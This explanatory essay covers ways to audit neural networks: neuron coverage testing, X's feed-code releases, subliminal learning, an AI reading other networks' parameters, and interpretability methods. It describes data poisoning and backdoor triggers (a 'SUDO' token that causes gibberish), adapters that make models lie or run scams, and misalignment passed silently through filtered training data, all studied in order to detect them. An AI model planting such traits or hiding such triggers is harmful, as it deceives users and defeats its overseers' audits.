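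The testing tool DeepXplore alters an input until similar networks give different outputs for it, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It found thousands of errors. In one case, a self-driving network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned towards the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

The errors were real, but they are weak evidence for neuron coverage because the tool was also searching for disagreement. On images of handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal made the tests more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in one run. The researchers argue that variety matters more, since many of the extra disagreements probably had the same cause.

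Full neuron coverage can mislead because it measures only whether each neuron became active, while the network's answer also depends on how it combines the neurons' outputs. In the exclusive-or network, with a threshold of zero, the input (1, 1) activates both neurons, so one test achieves 100% coverage. If someone sets both output weights to zero, the network answers 0 to every input. The same test still activates both neurons and gets the right answer, although the network is now wrong on half of all possible inputs.

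Larger studies soon cast doubt on the measure. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 image-recognition networks and found that raising coverage did not make a network more robust, meaning better at withstanding small, deliberate changes to its input. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. They added a term that raised coverage by activating more neurons, then generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. The correlation between coverage and the number of errors found was strongly positive in only 2 of 64 comparisons and negative in 33. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose.

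*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier successes occurred because adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space that these measures divide up. A search designed to find them will therefore succeed whether or not it raises coverage.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) was an attempt at a better measure. It drops the threshold and records how much each neuron in a layer varies and how the neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that its value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with values of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The designers tried to fix this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends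 on the order of the tests. Shuffling them lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues still defend the general idea of coverage. They argue that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, and that even in ordinary software a test that exposes a bug may cover very little of the program. They have a fair objection to judging coverage only by the errors it finds, but it doesn't restore the original claim that high neuron coverage shows testers have exercised the network's rules.

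*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. It compared test inputs altered in ways that caused errors with inputs altered by harmless noise. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so coverage mostly reflected that an input was new. Coverage was a better measure of variety. It was correctly higher for more spread-out sets of tests in 26 of 33 set-ups, and for sets with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. Ren and colleagues call the measures "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. A tester can reasonably use neuron coverage to spot a repetitive set of tests, but a high score is not evidence that the model behaves well.

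### Two releases of X's code

The social network X has twice published the code that fills its users' feeds, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in January 2026. Between the two releases, a trained transformer, the type of network used in large language models, took over most of the ranking.

X lists more than two dozen components in the older code. One sorted users into communities, a second estimated how likely one user was to interact with another, and a third scored each user's reputation. About half the posts in a feed came from accounts the user followed. A fast ranking model picked out promising posts, and a neural network called the heavy ranker put them in order. Other code hid or demoted posts for reasons including legal compliance and protecting revenue.

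So trained networks already did part of the work in 2023, but they relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that a person chose to calculate. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a commentary on the newer code, also describes a leaked file of weights for different kinds of reaction. A user's report counted for about −369, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted for +75. If the network predicts a 2% chance of such a reply and a 0.5% chance of a report, the reply adds 1.5 to the post's score and the report subtracts about 1.8. The weights show that the company treated a report as almost five times as important as such a reply, but they don't show which posts the network expects people to report.

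On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish within a week all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January. The code came from xAI, Musk's AI company, and uses a transformer adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model. The transformer uses a person's past activity to predict the probability of each kind of reaction to a post. xAI says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb that someone wrote into the program). The code still filters posts and combines the predictions into a weighted final score, so people still make some of the decisions.

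Neither release is described as containing the parameters that ranked real users' feeds. xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), the guide to the ranking part of the January release, calls its contents "example code" and the transformer a "sample" implementation. The software that mixes advertisements into the feed was also missing, despite Musk's promise. Ludovico Bessi, who writes the newsletter *Machine Learning At Scale*, reports that a May update added it, along with a small trained model that outsiders can run on their own computers. Bessi also notes that the update adds to each request a score for how much two users' follows overlap. If the ranking model uses that score, xAI has already brought back a hand-engineered feature.

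Outside researchers can learn a good deal about the system's design from these releases. They can see where posts come from, for instance, and that the 2026 transformer scores each candidate post independently of the others. But they can't tell whether the feed favours angry posts or one political party, because that depends on predictions made with the missing parameters, and experiments on the small model show only how that model behaves.

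Readers could judge more from the 2023 code because people had chosen and named the features. By 2026, most of those choices were encoded in the model's parameters. Although the company published its newer code more fully, that code determined less of what users saw.

### Reviewing the data instead

The first difficulty in reviewing the training data, which shapes the parameters, is its size. The Pile, a collection of text used to train a family of small research models called Pythia, takes up 800 gigabytes. At six bytes a word and 250 words a minute, a person reading without a break would need about 1,000 years to finish it, and commercial models are trained on larger collections. Developers therefore rely on programs to screen the text, and people read samples.

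Screening the training data can find private addresses, known malware, and perhaps the kind of insecure code that caused emergent misalignment. It works only if harmful examples look different from harmless ones. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where they don't, which they called subliminal learning.

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They filtered out any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers without showing it the prompt about cats. The student became more likely to say "cat" when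 asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, they found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. When the team trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher, the student became misaligned too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also transferred in eight other kinds of fine-tuning task, although the strength of the transfer varied greatly. In text summarisation, for example, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

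### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team saw no transfer between models that began training from different random parameters, and their explanation of transfer depends on the models starting from the same ones. For example, a network might have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. Its answer to any question about numbers is $a + b$, and its enthusiasm for cats is $a$. If a developer makes a cat-loving teacher by raising $a$ to 1, the teacher's answer about numbers also rises to 1.

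A student now starts with both parameters at zero and trains only on the teacher's answers about numbers. Its loss is

$$L = (a + b - 1)^2$$

The slope is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on numbers, and its enthusiasm for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5, even though cats never came up in training.

In a network that started with different parameter values, the same parameters might have different effects. Suppose its enthusiasm for cats is $a - b$. The same training again raises both parameters to 0.5, but the enthusiasm stays at zero. Cloud's team proved more generally that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction if both started with the same parameter values.

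Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from the students in controlled ways. For each pairing, they counted the runs in which the student favoured the chosen animal more than any student in a control group. The table gives their results for models with 160 million parameters. The gain is the median over the counted runs, in percentage points.

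| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect still occurs between models with different starting points, but it is far weaker. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability. In larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and a model from the OLMo family. These results suggest that developers should worry most about data from models that share their own model's origins. Companies often use such data, because they train new models on text from their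 existing ones.

### What a data screen can miss

Tang and colleagues also looked for the part of the data that carries the preference. They replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, with each number as likely to be drawn as the teacher was to begin a list with it. These artificial lists produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect in the 160-million-parameter models, and between 5% and 36% in models with about a billion parameters. Cloud's team had found that shuffling the numbers across answers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models.

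In either case, no individual list looks suspicious. A reviewer who compared the frequencies with those from an ordinary model might notice a difference, but would still have to work out that the difference indicated a fondness for cats.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. When they used Qwen's default system prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, the model named wolves up to 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was only 12.9% in tests without that prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, so they regard it as a side effect of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model by training all the parameters, which suggests that LoRA is not the whole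 explanation.

This fragility makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to plant a trait on purpose. But it also makes the trait easy for a reviewer to miss, because a tester who left out the right system prompt would have concluded that the model was normal.

Other kinds of training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

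A reviewer can still learn from the data's history. The filtered number lists look harmless whichever model wrote them, but with a record of their source, the reviewer could learn that they came from a model with a particular trait, and whether that model shares a starting point with the one in training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a method, called STIFLE, for discovering subliminal traits in a dataset. Such methods examine the data's effect on a model, which a reviewer can't see by reading the data.

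## What can be learned by reading the parameters directly

People can't review a large model's parameters as they would code, but another AI model might be able to. In November 2026, researchers at MIT announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had read, written and repaired the parameters of other networks. Rikiya Takehi, the lead researcher, suggested that models may come to treat parameters "like readable, editable code", according to Franzen's *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026). Other researchers repeated several of the experiments within days and found that Astra could recover the whole procedure from a network that another AI model had written, but only part of it from trained networks.

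### What Astra did with and without Python

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) coined the term "weight-space programming" for a language model reading or setting another network's parameters by reasoning about them, without gradient descent. In one test, the language model Astra received a network's 17,253 parameters as text, with no tools, and correctly identified the game the network played as Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra also wrote networks that played simple games, and it edited a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, raising its score on the MATH-500 set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

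In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, the computational linguist Matthew Honnibal (2026) sorted the experiments by what Astra could use in each. The announcement presents the results together, so a reader could easily assume that Astra got them all in the same way.

| Task | Parameters | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw numbers only | 4 of 4 |
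| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | The game's rules, no tools | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw numbers only | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a driving network that gets stuck | 172,000 | Raw numbers and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | Beat trained networks |
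| Name the language a small model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Spot which model flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Improve Qwen at maths | 800 million | Python, up to 50 batches of practice problems | 7.9% to 48.1% |

The largest network that Astra analysed just by reading the raw numbers had 172,000 parameters. Whenever a task involved a real language model, Astra wrote and ran programs, as human engineers do when they analyse a network.

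Andreas Maier (2026) objects in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the reading tests involved very few cases. In the language test, Astra chose among three candidates, so a guess would be right one time in three. It was right in all six attempts but rated its confidence at only 0.48 to 0.62. It failed all four attempts to spot the flattering model from the parameters alone. When the researchers also showed it the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right for all three pairs, which guessing would achieve one time in eight.

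### How the Qwen edit worked

The Qwen result attracted the most attention, but it involved little reading of parameters. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, and 93% of its answers to the maths problems reached the 32,768-token limit. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Nathan Barry (2026) used the published logs to retrace what Astra did about this.

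Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned normally and the other went round in circles. It ran Qwen on all eight, averaged the activations at one layer for each kind of text, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a list of 1,024 numbers, $u$, that describes how Qwen's activations shift when it loops. Astra then edited two layers. In each, a table of parameters turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output, and each neuron has its own column, $w_j$, in that table. The edit was

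$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

The product $u \cdot w_j$ measures how strongly column $w_j$ pushes Qwen towards looping. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the push, and a larger value reverses it. When Astra tried several values on practice problems, accuracy rose from about 9% to 33% with $\alpha = 1$ and to 48% with $\alpha = 3$. Replacing $u$ with a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used $\alpha = 6$ on just 64 columns in each layer.

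Astra found the fault by running the model and the size of the repair by trial and error. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established method of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. Astra had searched for eight hours to find which columns to change and by how much. Barry replaced that search with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes and did about as well while changing one-eighth as many parameters.

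The edit also added no mathematical ability. Astra could barely improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a test score may come from search rather than understanding. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing parameters, found that models still lack the precision to patch large language models without serious damage elsewhere. A successful edit to a network is much weaker evidence of understanding than a bug fix in ordinary software, where the reviewer has usually understood the surrounding lines.

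### Why the input layer reveals the game

Naming a game from 17,253 raw numbers counts as reading parameters, but most of those numbers are unusually easy to interpret. The network receives the game as a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell has five inputs, which show whether it contains, for example, the player or an obstacle, and Astra's prompt defined these inputs. Each of the resulting 500 inputs connects to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters multiply an input with a known meaning and a known place on the board.

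Training leaves a map of the game in these parameters. If a neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a total $z$, the slope that gradient descent uses for one of its parameters is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the input that the parameter multiplies. If that input is zero throughout training, the slope is always zero and the parameter keeps its small starting value. The paddle in Breakout never leaves the bottom row, so the parameters for "player" change only for cells in that row.

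Sean Goedecke's *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) displays this map with three lines of Python. For each input, the program squares the 32 parameters, adds the squares and takes the square root. A plot of the results shows the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man. Goedecke argues that a person who saw these plots could name at least three of the four games. Astra did the equivalent arithmetic without running code, which a person could hardly do, but it didn't need to work out how the network chooses its moves.

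### Turning a written network back into code

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments over three days at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The results on writing networks held up. Takehi's team had reported a Breakout score of 517, and Astra's new networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't remembering a network from its training data, the researchers created mirror-image and upside-down versions of Breakout. A network written for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version, while the ones Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515.

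The team suspected that Astra first devises a strategy and then translates it into parameters. This would produce a compiled network, one whose parameters are deliberately written to carry out a known program. In the Breakout network from the original experiment, only 815 of the 20,486 parameters are nonzero, and some are as large as 1,000. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly every parameter is in use, and the median size is 0.08.

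A parameter's size matters because many networks apply a function called tanh to each neuron's total, which squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. If a neuron has one input and a parameter of 200, inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of almost exactly 1 and −1. The neuron acts as a switch, which a programmer can write as an `if` statement. With a parameter of 0.08, the outputs are about 0.08 and −0.08, and their effect depends on what many other neurons contribute.

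To test the idea, the researchers asked two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to independently translate Astra's Breakout network into Python. The models knew the game's rules and could use Python to analyse the parameters, but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. One took about four minutes and the other about six. The researchers then compared the programs with the network in 49,189 game states. Both programs chose the same action as the network in every state, whereas random choices among the six possible actions would have matched it in about 8,200.

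Both models also explained the network in the same way. Two neurons track the direction of the ball and four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither model found any connection to the bricks. A reviewer can judge this description much as they would judge the loan rule, and would see that the network keeps the ball in play without aiming at the bricks.

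The method also worked on networks that played badly. The models translated three others, with scores of 336, 14 and 1, into programs that matched them in every state tested, including their mistakes. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes earlier work that recovered program code from networks compiled with Tracr, a tool that converts programs into transformer parameters.

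Developers could in principle make their models reviewable by compiling them, but compiling works best for tasks that don't need a network. On Breakout, for example, Astra's Python program scored 696, while its networks averaged 457. For many tasks that people train networks to do, nobody knows how to write the program. When the Turing team asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, 82% for a simple method that compares each picture with the average picture of each digit, and 97% for a trained network of the same design.

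That gap may narrow, though the evidence comes from recognising digits, a far simpler task than holding a conversation. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (2026), Lex Toumbourou gave Claude Fable 5.2 a different network design and 50 rounds of feedback on its errors, and the digit-recognition networks it built reached about 90% accuracy. Claude built them from hand-designed detectors for lines, loops and corners, much as computer-vision engineers did before they learned to train such detectors.

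### What Astra missed in trained networks

The Turing team also repeated the reading tests on trained networks. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. The models could answer with any game they knew, so the test had no fixed chance level. To see how well the models would do by guessing, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each table of parameters. Both models then did no better than guessing.

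Smaller models did worse. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reported success with a 27-billion-parameter model, but in the Turing tests the same model named the right game in only 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the parameters were shuffled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks with a median confidence of 80%, so a model's stated confidence is poor evidence that it has read anything from the parameters.

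To find out whether Astra had read more than the layout, the team trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, moles appear briefly at nine holes, and the player has to walk to a mole and hit it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In a shooting game, the player is confined to the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots instead of moving the player. In the third, the player is a falling asteroid that has to hit a spaceship while dodging its bullets.

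Astra recovered the layout of each game in every run. It found the nine holes and named Whac-A-Mole all three times. An earlier network with less training had learned to use only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt, which is good evidence that it was reading the parameters and not just recalling a familiar game.

It mostly failed to work out the rules, though. In Whac-A-Mole, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and the hitting action as one to avoid. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets, and all three times it called the asteroid game Frogger, which is about crossing a road. In only one of three runs, it correctly inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots, because the player had strong parameters for those actions but never left the middle row.

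This result contrasts sharply with the Breakout translation, even though the compiled and trained networks are almost the same size. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Astra could use Python to translate the compiled network but had no tools for the new games. But the small, overlapping parameters of a trained network are also harder to turn into rules. Nanda and colleagues did recover the full procedure of a trained network, the one that adds on a dial, but they knew its task and could run it as often as they liked. Most of Astra's mistakes were about what a network does with an action, which an auditor needs to know.

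### Looking for a poisoned language model

The MIT researchers had suggested that a model might one day audit another without running it, so the Turing team tried this on small language models. They trained models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them to write gibberish whenever they saw a secret trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Astra received one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to pick the poisoned one by reading the files, without running any code. The later tests used adapters, small sets of additional parameters that change a model's behaviour.

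| Comparison | Astra's score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Clean model and one poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless adapter and one that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and one with a hidden trigger, two effort settings | 13 and 17 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

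Someone tossing a coin would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. They would get at least seven right 17% of the time, so the second result could easily be luck. They would get at least 23 of 32 right about 1% of the time. These odds make Astra's results look somewhat stronger than they are, because the runs reused the same few models. If Astra had picked a model for some irrelevant but consistent reason, one lucky choice could have made it right ten times in a row.

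Astra's explanations for the perfect score suggest it had found a real difference between the clean and poisoned models. Language models have some special tokens that almost never appear in ordinary text. The parameters for a few of these still looked as they did before training in the clean model but had changed in the poisoned one, a clue similar to the unused cells in the game networks. Astra took the tokens for the trigger, but the researchers think the changes came from the gibberish, which they had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. If so, a poisoned model that responded to its trigger with ordinary words, such as insecure code or a false medical claim, wouldn't have these changes.

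Astra did not identify the trigger or the harmful behaviour in any of these tests. For the model with poison added at the end, it usually concluded wrongly that the model would stop writing too early. Such results are of some use to an auditor who knows that one of two models is bad. But an auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, and the experiments didn't test that case.

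Researchers can learn more when they have a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, because they can subtract its parameters from the current ones. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the main directions of this difference and monitors whether the model's activations move along them. The method stopped up to 100% of attacks that used a hidden trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed, including some hidden behaviours. Both methods examine only what changed, so they can't reveal a fault that the earlier copy already had.

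### A calculator or the parameters

When the MIT experiments changed whether Astra could see the parameters, they often also changed whether it could run code. Liu and Yang (2026) tested these separately in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks to predict the risk of death within a month for simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the networks they planted an extra relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two made-up laboratory values were both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. It passed if the planted effect in its formula had the right sign and was at least half as strong as in the network.

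| Parameters | Parameters as text, no tools | Calculator and parameters | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The figures without tools come from runs with a standard one-sentence instruction. Because the answer is a formula, guessing has no fixed success rate, so Liu and Yang also used networks with nothing planted in them. Astra, with the calculator, raised no false alarms in 21 runs on those networks. In runs without tools on networks of 3,457 parameters, repeated attempts at the same network often gave very different formulas. Some put the planted effect at zero or at more than twice its real size.

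Astra's replies show why it failed at this size. To see how a network behaves across all patients, it has to calculate the output for many inputs, and each calculation takes thousands of multiplications. Astra wrote that it couldn't do all the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the network behaves near one average patient and assumed that the same pattern held everywhere else. Its answer was correct near that patient but a poor guide to how the network behaves for others.

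With a calculator, Astra could do the sweep, and then it no longer needed the parameters. Suppose $f(a, b)$ is the network's risk score, on a logarithmic scale, when the two laboratory values are $a$ and $b$ and everything else stays fixed. An auditor can find out whether the values act together by making four queries and calculating

$$D = f(8, 8) - f(8, 2) - f(2, 8) + f(2, 2)$$

If each value affects the risk separately, the terms cancel and $D$ is zero. The relationship that Liu and Yang planted in their simulated patients makes $D$ about 1.58. The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't require access to the parameters, and reordering the neurons doesn't change the result.

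In another test, the researchers left most deaths among women farmers over 65 out of the training records, and the network learned to underestimate the risk for this group. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all six runs, three of them without access to the parameters. In one run with the parameters, it also wrongly flagged an unbiased network. An ordinary search program found the group in under a second, though it put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65 and its designers knew what kind of group to look for. Without tools, Astra declined to answer in all three runs with the standard instruction, but found the group in two of three runs when told to make reasonable assumptions and give its best estimate.

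Query access did so well here partly because these networks have at most 20 inputs, all with known meanings, and their output changes smoothly, so a few well-chosen queries reveal a lot. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, and a small change of wording can alter the answer completely. Liu and Yang caution that their results may not transfer to other kinds of network or to problems of unknown form.

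Rare triggers are even harder to find. The women farmers made up about 4% of patients, so a random sample of 100 would miss them less than 2% of the time. If a trigger consists of three particular tokens in a row, a random choice of three tokens would match it once in $10^{15}$ tries. Reading the parameters has an advantage in principle, because they determine the response to the trigger whether or not anyone types it. But in the Turing tests, Astra had all the parameters and never found a trigger. Liu and Yang showed that an auditor doesn't need the parameters when queries expose the fault, but neither experiment shows how to find a trigger that queries miss.

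### From thousands of parameters to trillions

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model is almost two million times as large as the largest network in Liu and Yang's study. It is nearly 370 times as large as the Turing team's language models, which have 190 million parameters each, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 5,000 times as large as those. Even at 190 million parameters, an AI reader may see only a small part of the file. When the team gave the poisoning test to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it had read around 10 million tokens in the runs that reached the length limit. The two models it was comparing contain 380 million numbers in total, so it saw less than 3% of them in those runs, even if each number took only one token.

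AI models are quickly getting better at reading parameters directly. In the Turing tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, mostly guessed and answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. Future models may be able to read much larger networks, especially with tools.

Large models also differ from the game networks in the share of their parameters that multiply an input a person can name. In the 17,253-parameter network, 93% do. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each represented by a list of 10,000 numbers, has about a billion parameters in its token table. If the whole model has a trillion parameters, the table contains 0.1% of them. Most of the rest multiply the outputs of earlier layers, which nobody has labelled.

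## Taking a network apart into neurons, features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have been trying to supply the missing labels by working out what each part of a trained network does and how the parts work together. In 2021 a team at Anthropic compared this to turning a program's machine code back into "human-readable source code", as the blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. If this work succeeded, a reviewer could read a language model roughly as they read the loan rule.

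Source code of this kind would need named parts and a description of how they connect. Researchers call the parts features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable step. For years, looking for features in single neurons seemed not to work, although it was the obvious place to start.

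### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the most famous case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Such a neuron can mislead a reviewer in the same way as a variable called `income` that sometimes holds the applicant's age. If the neuron strengthens the network's answer "taxi", a reviewer who had labelled it "cat" would conclude that the network confuses cats with taxis, when it may only be using the neuron's response to cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, October 2023) concluded that the individual neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

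### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the overlapping of more features than a network has neurons. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. We can draw the activations of two neurons as a point on a flat sheet, with one neuron's value across and the other's up. Only two directions on the sheet can be at right angles, so three features have to overlap. They overlap least when they point 120 degrees apart:

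$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87, or −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5. These false readings for absent features are called interference.

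| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The next layer can replace negative readings with zero, which removes the interference when only one feature is present. When two are present, their readings fall to half their proper strength, and when all three are present, the readings cancel to zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, B or C is present in only about 2% of the inputs that contain A.

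Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The one that gives the height responds to B and C in opposite directions. B and C don't need to be similar, and they share the neuron only because it could represent both.

Large models have much more room for features. In a list of 10,000 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, so a network could store far more than 10,000 features with little interference. Anthropic's researchers showed that training can produce this kind of packing in a very small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes. Reading features back gets harder when many are present at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a network that does this with simple weighted sums needs nearly four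 times the width when the number of features present doubles. A method that searches for the fewest features that explain the activations needs only about twice the width.

These results show that networks could use superposition, but nobody has proved that large language models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves imply it. The survey adds that the tools researchers built to undo superposition can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success isn't proof either.

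### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations $x$, rewrites it as a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the original from $f$:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of parameters, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are lists of constants. Each number in $f$ should give the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ gives its direction. Gradient descent sets all these parameters by lowering the loss

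$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The term $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises inaccuracy. The sum $\sum_i f_i$ adds up the strengths of all the features in use, so it penalises using many features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of this second penalty. Each column of $W_d$ is held to a length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match, without using fewer features.

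On the flat sheet, an autoencoder that has learned the directions A, B and C can rebuild the point (1, 0) exactly with strengths of 1, 0 and 0. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 also work, because B and C together cancel one unit of A. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty pushes the autoencoder to use only A.

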